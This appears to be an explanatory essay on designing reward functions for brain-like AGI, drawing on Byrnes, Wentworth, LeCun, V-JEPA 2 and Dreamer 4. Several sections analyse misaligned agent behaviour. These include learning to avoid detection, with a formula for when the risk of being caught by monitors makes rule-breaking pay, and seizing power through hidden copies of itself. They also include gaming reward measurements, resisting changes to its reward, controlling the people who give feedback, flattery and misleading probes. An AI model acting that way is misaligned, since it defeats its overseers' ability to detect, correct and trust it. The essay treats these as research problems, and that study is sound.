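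Some anatomical evidence supports this account. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the detailed innate circuitry to be. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of a learning centre, as one would expect if many predictors each had their own teaching signal. The part of the brain made up mostly of cortex and striatum accounts for 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs, which suggests that flexible intelligence needs a large Learning Subsystem.

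None of this proves that the learning parts start out with random contents, and one finding may be evidence against it. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links chicks' innate preference for certain kinds of motion to activity in the lateral septum, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. The signal could come from the brainstem and only pass through the lateral septum, but someone would have to test this.

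### Does the cortex start from scratch?

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues for his belief that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is no more useful than random output until it has learned something. It can still have innate learning rules, large-scale wiring and sensitive periods.

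One argument is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, even though different areas handle vision, language and movement. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain that. Another is that the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells seem to combine nearby inputs at random, so whatever receives their output has to learn what it means before it can use it.

Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Brain regions below the cortex seem to control most of their movements, but researchers have argued for decades about whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music can also make babies stick out their tongues. Even behaviour at birth may be partly learned. Turner cites research that traced the pecking of newly hatched chicks to movements they had developed inside the egg.

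Byrnes is confident in the assumption mainly because it has helped explain many other facts about the brain, a reason that is difficult for anyone else to check. He is unsure how many neuroscientists agree, because few have asked the question in this form.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject learning from scratch. They hold that the mind has innate modules specialised for particular tasks, so genes might have direct access to some of the concepts that Turner considers inaccessible to them. Byrnes concedes that the difficulty of explaining social instincts could be a reason to give up learning from scratch. A desire for admiration appears early in children and probably in every culture, and innate modules would explain it without a long chain of crude signals.

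In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued instead that animals learn too little and too fast for learning to account for most of their behaviour. He held that evolution has given them highly structured brains, and that the genome carries a compressed version of the wiring. On this view, evolution is something like pretraining and a lifetime of learning is like fine-tuning, so brains would have two stages.

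Byrnes objects that Zador never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. Innate behaviour could come entirely from the brainstem, as it seems to when a mouse runs from a bird. The human genome is also too small to set each synapse individually, the way pretraining sets each weight. It holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, which leaves less than one bit for every 12,000 synapses. But Zador's argument doesn't depend on genes setting each synapse, because a short set of rules can generate a large and useful structure.

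Nobody has settled how much useful structure the cortex starts with. If it starts with a lot, an AGI that copied only the brain's learning rules might lack something important, and its developers would need their own substitute for evolution, which could be a form of pretraining. That substitute would still differ from a language model's pretraining. Natural selection acted on animals' behavior, so it shaped drives and knowledge together, with no stage that had concepts but no goals. Turner's argument would also hold, since even a cortex that starts with a lot of structure could store the concept of death in an unpredictable place.

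### What a programmer could do

Programmers have a further problem, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer, not things they sense. They want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, and that includes strangers they will never meet. Wentworth writes a person's utility U as a function of latent variables X, the hidden facts behind what the person observes. The person can act only on an estimate:

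E[U(X) | what the person has observed]

An AI that learns from people's judgements is learning from estimates based on what they notice. Suppose an AI asks a woman to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but she notices it only where news reports show mass graves. She ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

Asking her to rank actions instead would not help much, because she would have to foresee everything each action causes. She might have no concept for some of the results, just as a premodern thinker would have had none for genetic engineering. People may also value things that don't exist. Wentworth asks, for example, what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

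Turner's argument is about how a reward could reach a concept inside an agent, while Wentworth's is about what a person's concept refers to in the world. A programmer would need to answer both questions, and no available method is enough to answer both.

A crude proxy, such as a reward for every smile on camera, doesn't depend on the agent's learned concepts, but what looks like a smile may be a grimace. Crude proxies work for animals partly because of where they live. If a chick's detector for its mother also accepts boxes, this does little harm in a nest, where the only large moving object is usually a hen. A capable agent, however, could rearrange its surroundings to trigger its detector as often as possible.

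A classifier trained beforehand would work better. Language models already have a concept of honesty, so the reward function could send one of them a record of the agent's behaviour and give reward when it classifies the agent as honest. Nobody would then have to find the concept in the agent's network. But the classifier's only input is the record, so the agent is rewarded for appearing honest, as in Wentworth's example. The agent may also come to value the favourable classification instead of honesty. If developers keep retraining the classifier, they have to notice its mistakes before the agent learns to exploit them.

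Developers could instead combine an innate detector with a learned predictor, as animals do. The predictor might start from faces and voices and come to respond to any thought of a person, including one the agent has never met. Byrnes's proposals for sympathy and approval rewards build on this design. However, what the predictor learns would depend on the agent's early experience, and it could learn the wrong target, as goslings did when they imprinted on boots. The human version also fails in some people. Byrnes notes that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world perfectly well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts.

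Choosing when the predictor should stop learning from the detector would also be a problem. If it never stops, a clever enough agent will learn exactly what sets the detector off, including false alarms, and the predictor will respond to those triggers instead of to people. If it stops early, it will keep responding to the same patterns in the network while further learning changes what they mean. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raised a similar worry about fast-learning AGIs, whose kindness would have to survive large changes in how they understand the world. A chick's predictor, by contrast, only has to work until the chick grows up, and only among the same few birds.

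Unlike genes, programmers can wait until a particular network has learned the concept, look for it there and connect it to the reward. But by then the agent will already have goals.

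## A reward function meant to last a lifetime

Developers who can't wait for an agent to form its concepts would have to write its reward function before it has learned anything. Because the agent never stops learning, the function would have to keep training it toward the right values for as long as it runs, which would completely replace the alignment pass. But the same code would have to work both when the agent can barely recognise a face and when it knows exactly how the code works.

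A small change to this code can have a huge effect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero learning the board game Reversi with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two signs, the same algorithm becomes superhuman at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions, which would include work on curiosity and on inferring rewards from human behaviour.

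A reward function only has to produce signals from which the critic will learn good goals, and it need not describe those goals itself. Byrnes remarks in a discussion of *Reward Function Design* that a programmer who could write the desired motivation perfectly in code could put it straight into the agent's planner and delete the reinforcement learning.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes to model the reward function on human social drives, because they have made at least some people both kind and capable. *Social drives 1* (2025) traces many of these drives to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its reward depends on whether another person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

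| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would store the friend-or-enemy setting.

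Sympathy reward is pleasure when a friend seems to feel pleasure and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben burn his hand. Innate detectors and the predictors trained on them detect a person in pain, and the circuit sends a negative reward. Anna's critic then lowers the value of what she was just thinking about, Ben being hurt. She runs cold water over his hand, his face relaxes, and her displeasure lifts, so the critic raises the value of helping him. After enough events like this, Ben's comfort seems good to her as an end in itself. Byrnes calls this a desire, a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good.

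A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If Ben falls ill in another city, Anna can't see him suffer. If her reward function responded only to what she could see, each thought about his illness would bring a reward of 0. Her critic's estimate would drift to 0 as well, and she would gradually stop caring about friends she couldn't see. Byrnes proposes that in people the thought itself triggers a reward. If thinking about Ben's illness brings a reward of −0.5, the critic's estimate settles at −0.5 and Anna's concern lasts.

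The predictor that recognises suffering must also retain what it has learned. *Reward Function Design* suggests that it learns only when people are physically present, much as the spider predictor learns only from what is in view. Being alone therefore doesn't make Anna unlearn what suffering is.

Approval reward works similarly, but its trigger is how a friend or admired person feels about oneself. For example, a girl admits she broke a vase, and her father, whom she admires, is pleased with her for telling the truth. The reward arrives while she is thinking of herself as someone who told the truth, so that thought gains value. Later she can get a weaker reward just by imagining his reaction. *Social drives 2* (2025) guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and calls the resulting feeling pride.

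Pride also affects what people want to want. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. She will think of whichever one her friends admire as what she really wants, and of the other as a bad habit. An AGI that thought of honesty as what it really wanted might try to protect its own honesty, which would be very useful in a system whose weights keep changing.

Approval reward doesn't always lead to good behaviour. Impressing a friend tomorrow is an ordinary goal, and a person can reach it by lying. Pride in being honest rewards what the person is doing now, so it gives less reason to plan a deception. Approval reward produces both motives, and Byrnes doesn't offer a way to get only the pride.

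### What the drives get wrong

Sympathy reward makes it unpleasant to notice that someone is suffering, which gives people a reason to relieve the suffering but also a reason to ignore it. Byrnes thinks people avoid the displeasure by thinking about something else, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. An AGI could do the same, and might also be able to arrange never to learn about the suffering.

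A very sympathetic agent could be dangerous in another way. If sympathy were its only motive, it would favour slipping a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from doing this, because they care what the other person would think of them. The sympathy and approval rewards therefore need to be balanced, and nobody knows what balance would be right for a machine.

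A drive for approval has its own side effects, including flattery, hiding problems and taking credit for other people's work. Its influence also depends on whose approval the AGI cares about. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If an AGI came to see humans the way 13-year-olds see 40-year-olds, human disapproval would have little effect on it.

Programmers could leave out some human drives. Byrnes considers fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so the agent would never enjoy anyone's suffering. But in his theory, people understand each other partly by briefly simulating each other's feelings, and an agent with no spite might simulate spiteful people badly. He suspects an AGI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

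### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Almost every reward function in use today is what Byrnes calls behaviourist, meaning it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. A game score is behaviourist, and so is a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking, so the reward function must take input from the agent's network, as Anna's innate circuits do when the thought of Ben's illness upsets her.

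Byrnes illustrates the difference with a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens and gives his spouse a cup of bubble tea. The aliens are so far away that nobody will ever find out. He wouldn't press the button, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. An agent with a behaviourist reward function would lose no reward by pressing it, since the reward function has no access to the aliens or the thought.

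Curiosity rewards are also non-behaviourist, because they depend on what the agent already knows, but Byrnes thinks they make alignment harder.

### Does punishment teach "don't get caught"?

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a behaviourist reward function can punish only the lies it detects. Code written to make an agent honest by punishing its lies is therefore the same as code that punishes it for getting caught lying, and he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

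A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose breaking a rule gains the agent b if nobody notices and costs it c if somebody does, and the chance of detection is q. The average reward is

(1 − q)b − qc

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and a detection rate of 20 percent, this comes to −1.2. An agent that can't predict when it will get caught learns that breaking rules is bad. An agent that can predict it learns two separate values, −10 for breaking rules when somebody will notice and +1 for breaking them when nobody will. More generally, it profits from breaking a rule whenever it can recognise a situation in which

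q < b / (b + c)

Here the threshold is about 9 percent. A penalty of 100 would lower it to 1 percent, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

A weak agent can therefore learn honesty from the same reward function that leads a stronger one to learn concealment. This is especially a problem for an agent that never stops learning, because it will keep getting better at predicting when people are watching. The more complicated rule doesn't seem too hard to learn, either. Byrnes points out that MuZero's critic can learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

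Developers could set traps, giving the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes one. Byrnes compares such an agent to a man who has been harshly punished for several attempts to escape from prison. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, he will leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to be free. Byrnes still recommends traps as a check on the agent, but not as a way to change what it wants.

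Byrnes then extends the argument from small concealed violations to a wish to seize power. He argues that a secret copy of the agent on the internet would help with almost any goal, because it could earn money, buy computing power or put pressure on the agent's developers. He compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and decides he would love to go to space. It would be very hard to stop the child from wanting this, even though he can't go.

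Commenters thought "doomed" was too strong. One argued that developers reward an agent for what it does over a limited time, so training wouldn't favour a grab for power whose benefits came only later. Byrnes replied that people make plans that extend far beyond any period over which they have been rewarded. His ten-year-old, for example, had a 30-year career plan. This is a good reason to think a brain-like AGI could make such plans, but a weaker reason to think training would make it want power.

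The same commenter noted that AI assistants watching the agent would only need to be good enough that it couldn't systematically exploit their mistakes. The formula supports this, since the agent never gains on average by breaking rules if the chance of detection stays above 9 percent in every situation it can recognise. Byrnes conceded that assistants might limit how far the agent goes, but still expects it to find some gaps and learn from them.

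Parents, too, can punish only the lies they catch, yet many children grow up fairly honest. Byrnes attributes this to non-behaviourist rewards from the child's own brain, which her parents don't control. Approval reward gives people some reason to follow norms even when nobody will find out, much as someone may feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside, even though it can't get out. But Byrnes expects people to break norms more often when they are confident they won't be caught.

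Another commenter pointed out that rewarding thoughts may only move the problem, because an agent could learn to produce whatever pattern in its network triggers the reward for sincerity. People who avoid thinking about suffering already do something similar. Byrnes agreed in part, and said he still had to work out how far his argument applies to non-behaviourist rewards. He has therefore made a better case against behaviourist rewards than for non-behaviourist ones.

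*Physics of RL* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training favours reward-seeking, which is consistent with *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. But an agent that thinks about its reward doesn't necessarily deceive anyone, and the model doesn't test non-behaviourist rewards.

### A classifier trained on human judgements

Developers could use a network trained on people's judgements as the reward function, as in RLHF, instead of copying the brain. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it, so that developers don't have to define honesty in code.

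Byrnes replies that an agent able to fool people can also fool a network trained on their judgements, and that strong optimisation will find the network's errors.

Whether this ruins the method depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3. The best-scoring of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. In both cases the chosen plan is worth about half its score on average, but searching harder still produces better plans.

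Now suppose that one plan in a million exploits a flaw and so scores higher than any good plan could. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 0.01 percent chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Byrnes's argument depends on errors of this second kind, which are rare but very large. Neural networks are known to behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs, so it is reasonable to assume such errors in a classifier that stays fixed while the agent improves.

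Developers could penalise plans unlike anything in the classifier's training data, but Byrnes thinks that would also stop the agent from having new ideas. A commenter suggested a subtler version, in which the classifier estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from each score. A promising but unfamiliar plan would score badly at first, which would give the agent a reason to investigate it with a small, safe experiment. This wouldn't help if the agent had fooled the people who labelled the examples, because the classifier could then give a bad plan a high score with little estimated uncertainty.

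Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has said he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. The classifier would then no longer be a fixed target, but it would have to keep up with the agent throughout the agent's life.

### Rewards that adapt to their users

Silver and Sutton would also let the reward function change. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after a plan is carried out, to rewards based on an expert's opinion of the plan in advance. An agent rewarded for the expert's opinion could never discover a plan that the expert fails to appreciate. With a grounded reward, for example, a cake recipe would be judged by someone who had eaten the cake instead of by an expert who had only read the recipe.

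In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback on how satisfied she is then adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns from plentiful measurements, and at the upper level, a small amount of human feedback determines which measurements count towards the reward.

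The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to get the reward function right the first time. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause alarm, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. People manage each other in much the same way, by setting a target and changing it when somebody games it. The method also suits an agent that never stops learning, since its reward would be corrected for as long as it learned. Silver and Sutton admit that the method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

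In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes lists ways to game each measurement. The agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug her to make her sleep longer, or bribe whoever marks her Spanish exam. If the reward includes her satisfaction, the agent could force her to report that she is satisfied. Byrnes imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 such measurements and calls the space of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". A clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

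Byrnes says the original description is vague and that he may have misread it. His objection is strongest for an agent that can fully exploit a measurement before anyone reacts. With a weaker agent, the user will see the step counter on the paint shaker and complain, and changing the reward may be enough.

The two levels create a dilemma for a stronger agent, which has a reason to prevent any change to its reward if it cares about the present measurements, and a reason to control the person giving feedback if it cares about the feedback. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that an agent might escape this dilemma by treating reward as evidence about what is valuable rather than as the valuable thing itself. It would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case later evidence showed it was wrong. Someone would still have to write code that makes a learning agent treat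 its reward that way.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may need an answer soon. In the announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investor Sequoia Capital describes the company as scaling reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data, guided by the ideas in the paper.

### Would social drives work in a machine?

Byrnes is not confident in his own proposal either. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that giving an AGI human-like social instincts has severe problems that may have no solution. He is most worried that these instincts have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. Developers would have to maintain those conditions for as long as the agent runs, and he doubts that they could.

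His account of approval suggests why. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, because they can choose their company and others want to please them. A powerful AGI could even create its own admirers by copying itself. If it also thought 1,000 times faster than a person, waiting one minute for somebody's reaction would be like waiting almost 17 hours, so most of the approval it received would come from other machines or its own imagination. That approval might have little to do with what people wanted.

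Byrnes still thinks that human kindness shows a suitable reward function could exist. But that kindness evolved in creatures who needed each other, and it varies a lot from person to person. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he doesn't think an AGI with approval reward is definitely a great plan. At the end of the year, he said he didn't yet know what such an AGI would do.

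Byrnes planned to write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments in 2026. By early December, neither the pseudocode nor a simulation of an agent with sympathy and approval rewards seems to have appeared. Outside criticism has come mainly from readers' comments. The nearest thing to working code is a Python library presented in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022). It scores a robot in real time, using its designers' best guess at the social cues people respond to innately. It can also evaluate robots that were not trained with it, so it appears to be a behaviourist reward in Byrnes's sense.

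Researchers could test part of the idea without a brain-like AGI. A commenter on Byrnes's scheming essay proposed training small agents in a setting where they sometimes come across information they aren't supposed to use, like a programmer who sees the tests that will grade her code. Some agents would get ordinary rewards, and others would also get a penalty for patterns of thought that accompanied cheating early in training. The experiment would measure how quickly each group learned to cheat, and whether the penalty stopped the cheating or only changed the thoughts that came before it.

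## Learning the world first and adding goals afterwards

A reward function would be easier to write for an agent that already understood the world, and experiments on rats suggest that an animal can gain such knowledge before it has a goal to use it for. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units over 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found any and improved only a little. The third found food only from day 11 on. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary, shows this group improving dramatically on day 12, after a single rewarded day. According to *Tell me why*, these rats caught up with the group that had found food from the start and even became faster than it.

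Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats had learned the layout while wandering, but their behaviour hardly showed it until they had a reason to hurry.

The rats had motives even before the food appeared, though. *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the never-fed rats to the small reward of getting out of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

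Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt came closer to separating learning about the world from having a goal. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For a week, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty made four runs a day, two to each side. The researchers then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the next run, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty ones went right. But the rats were born with these drives and only had to combine them with what they had learned about the maze, which is easier than giving a goal to a creature that has none.

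### How a new reward can use an old map

One way to model latent learning is to split an agent's estimate of value into two parts:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)·R(s′)

M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to be in place s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. Researchers call M the successor representation, and the agent can learn it without any reward. When food appears, the agent has to learn only one new number, the reward where the food is, and its estimates for the whole maze change at once.

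Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated latent learning with neural networks in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. Agents that explored for 50 trials without reward, and were then rewarded for reaching the goal, learned the task faster than agents that had the reward from the start but had never explored.

M also depends on how the agent behaved while exploring. Suppose an agent at a junction went left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent, and that each step of delay multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9. Its M from the junction to the room on the right is then 0.09. If a reward of 5 appears in that room, the agent values the junction at 0.45, whereas an agent that had gone both ways equally often would value it at 2.25.

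Early exploration also affects how real rats learn. In one experiment that Menezes and colleagues describe, some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be, while researchers took others out wherever they happened to be. Once there was food, the first group learned fastest, but the second still learned faster than rats that had never explored. In a water tank, rats that had learned a wrong location for a hidden platform were slower at first than rats new to the tank, but soon overtook them. So a period without the final goal is useful, but it can make an agent quicker to learn some goals than others.

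### V-JEPA 2: goals as pictures

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a system at Meta that learns in this order and controls a robot arm. It starts with more than a million hours of internet video and no actions at all. The researchers hide parts of each clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into numbers, and a predictor guesses what numbers the encoder would give for the hidden parts. In simplified form, training minimises

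‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without this copy, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same numbers.

Because the network predicts its own internal representations instead of pixels, it can track a moving object and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" self-supervised learning.

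The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The predictor learned to use the current picture and a movement of the arm to predict the encoder's numbers for the next picture. The training used no rewards, no descriptions of tasks and no record of whether the operator had succeeded. The system had trained on over 16,000 hours of internet video for every hour of robot video.

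The goal comes last, when the robot is about to act. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system looks for the movement a that minimises

‖P(a; z) − z_g‖₁

where z stands for the current picture and z_g for the goal picture, both as the encoder represents them. The system samples 800 movements, picks the best, samples again around them, and does this ten times. It carries out the result, takes a new picture and plans again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

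Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model they had fine-tuned to imitate human operators. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
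| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

To pick up and place an object, the system needed people to supply three pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. Without the first two, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, which is hard because the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with their length and prediction errors accumulate. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

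V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as an input image instead of learning it as a critic does. Changing the image makes the same weights pursue a different goal, and nothing remains of the old one. This separates knowledge from goals cleanly, but it relies on plans being short. An agent that had to plan months ahead could not search through every movement. It would need a critic to evaluate unfinished plans, and the critic's values would be learned rather than supplied as an input.

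A picture is also a poor way to express most goals. It can show a cup on a plate, but not whether a report is honest or a patient consented to treatment. Assran and colleagues suggest giving goals in language instead, which would require connecting the world model to a language model.

### Dreamer 4: copying people, then practising in imagination

Dreamer 4 learns a critic only after it has learned about its world. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, including their mouse movements and key presses. The agent never played the real game during training.

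In the first phase, the world model learns to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. Most of this knowledge comes from the video alone. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of picture accuracy, the model achieved 85 and 100 percent of the improvement it gets from the full set of actions. With only ten hours of actions, it achieved 53 and 75 percent.

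In the second phase, the researchers add small networks to the world model. One learns to imitate the human players' actions (behaviour cloning). Another learns to predict reward for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The rewards come from a log of game events included with the recordings.

In the third phase, the actor and a new critic train inside the world model, as in DreamerV3. The world model stays frozen, and a KL penalty keeps the actor close to the behaviour it copied from people.

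The researchers tested each version in 1,000 hour-long games. The table shows how often it obtained each item.

| Item | Cloning from random weights | Cloning on top of the world model | With practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

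Learning to predict video first raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, and practising for reward then raised it to 29 percent. Knowledge gained without reward therefore made a large difference, but only the version that had practised ever found a diamond, in about seven of the 1,000 games. That version followed a list of 25 steps that the researchers had written, from cutting wood to mining the diamond.

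Hafner and colleagues also kept the agent's aims out of its predictions. The actor and the reward predictor receive the current task as an input, but the world model doesn't, so wanting a diamond can't make the agent expect one. In the second phase, the researchers trained the model's predictions on an ordinary sample of play rather than on selected successes, which would have made the model too optimistic.

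*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that now covers Dreamer 4, calls this recipe similar in spirit to the one used to train language models. Both start with prediction on a large, varied dataset and end with reinforcement learning. But a language model uses one network to predict and act, while Dreamer 4 has a separate part for each.

### What developers would gain

Dreamer 4 has the three features that a brain-like AGI would lack by default: human-like behaviour to start from, a final stage of training, and a point at which it has concepts but no goals. Because the patterns that represent concepts exist after the first phase, a reward function could refer to a concept once training on labelled examples has found its pattern. Dreamer 4's reward predictor works this way. Its labels came from *Minecraft*'s log, whereas people would have to supply the labels for honesty.

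Developers could also check what the model has learned before giving it goals. Assran and colleagues evaluated their encoder in a similar way, by freezing it and training a small network, called a probe, to identify what was happening in a video from the encoder's output. The probe was right 77.3 percent of the time on a test that depends on understanding human movements, although the encoder had learned without any labels. Another probe predicted what a cook would do one second later, and the right answer, out of 3,568 possible ones, was among its first five guesses about 40 percent of the time.

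Probing a model before adding goals has an advantage over inspecting a finished agent, because a model that only predicts has no goal that would give it a reason to mislead the probe. An agent with goals might have such a reason if it knew that developers would retrain it when the probe found something they didn't want. So far, though, the probes have identified movements and objects, which are much easier to label than motives. A probe that misjudges nearly a quarter of ordinary clips would also make a poor reward function, because a strong agent would look for situations the probe gets wrong.

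Byrnes considered a similar order in 2023. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* suggests that a brain-like AGI might begin training in a passive, purely self-supervised mode. It could learn what people mean by "human flourishing" before it was able to resist its developers. They would then find that concept in the network, perhaps by looking at which parts become active when somebody in a video says the words, and edit the critic to value it. Byrnes admits that this method could pick out "a person saying these words" instead, so the developers would have to study when the candidate was active and what it was connected to.

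### LeCun's built-in costs

V-JEPA 2 is a piece of a larger design by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning and a member of the V-JEPA 2 team. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that plans with a self-supervised world model and chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hardwired, so learning can't change it. It plays the part of pain, hunger and other innate drives. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs. LeCun wants the IC to be fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift towards something its designers didn't intend.

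In later talks LeCun added guardrails, fixed terms in the agent's objective that apply whatever the task. The agent would search for the plan that best meets this objective when it acts, so a guardrail would constrain the choice of plan directly instead of shaping habits during training. LeCun considers this safer than fine-tuning a language model, which can make bad answers rarer but can't rule them out.

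How well a guardrail works depends on how well the agent recognises what the guardrail refers to. Suppose a robot can take a direct route with a penalty of 2 or a detour with a penalty of 5, and hitting a person adds a penalty of 1,000. If the robot is sure that somebody is lying in the direct route, it will take the detour. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shape on the floor is a person, the expected penalty for the direct route is 3, so it will drive straight on.

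V-JEPA 2's planner has one fixed limit of this sort. It never considers a movement of more than about 13 centimetres, because the model had seen few larger ones in training. This limit is easy to enforce because the robot measures distance directly. By contrast, LeCun's examples of intrinsic drives include feeling good when nearby people are joyful, and no instrument measures joy. Learning the world first would help, since developers could train a detector for joy on the finished encoder and then freeze both. But V-JEPA 2 includes neither intrinsic costs nor a critic, so its success with cups and boxes is little evidence of whether they would work. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how to write intrinsic costs that would make a powerful agent safe.

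### What watching can't teach

A model that only watches may miss what it could learn by acting, and both systems provide evidence of this. After a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could predict what was missing from a clip, but it needed the robot data to predict the effects of its own movements. Dreamer 4 also needed some recorded actions. A small amount of action data was enough in both cases, so the objection is correct but not very serious for moving an arm or playing a familiar game.

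The problem is more serious where nobody has made recordings. *Minecraft* has an underworld called the Nether, full of lava and red blocks. When Hafner and colleagues trained a world model only on video of the ordinary world, it predicted the Nether poorly. When they added video of the Nether without any actions, the model could predict the effects of actions there fairly well, although it had only seen actions in the ordinary world. The video mattered more than the actions, but somebody still had to go to the Nether to record it. An AGI meant to make scientific discoveries will need observations that don't exist yet, so it will have to run experiments.

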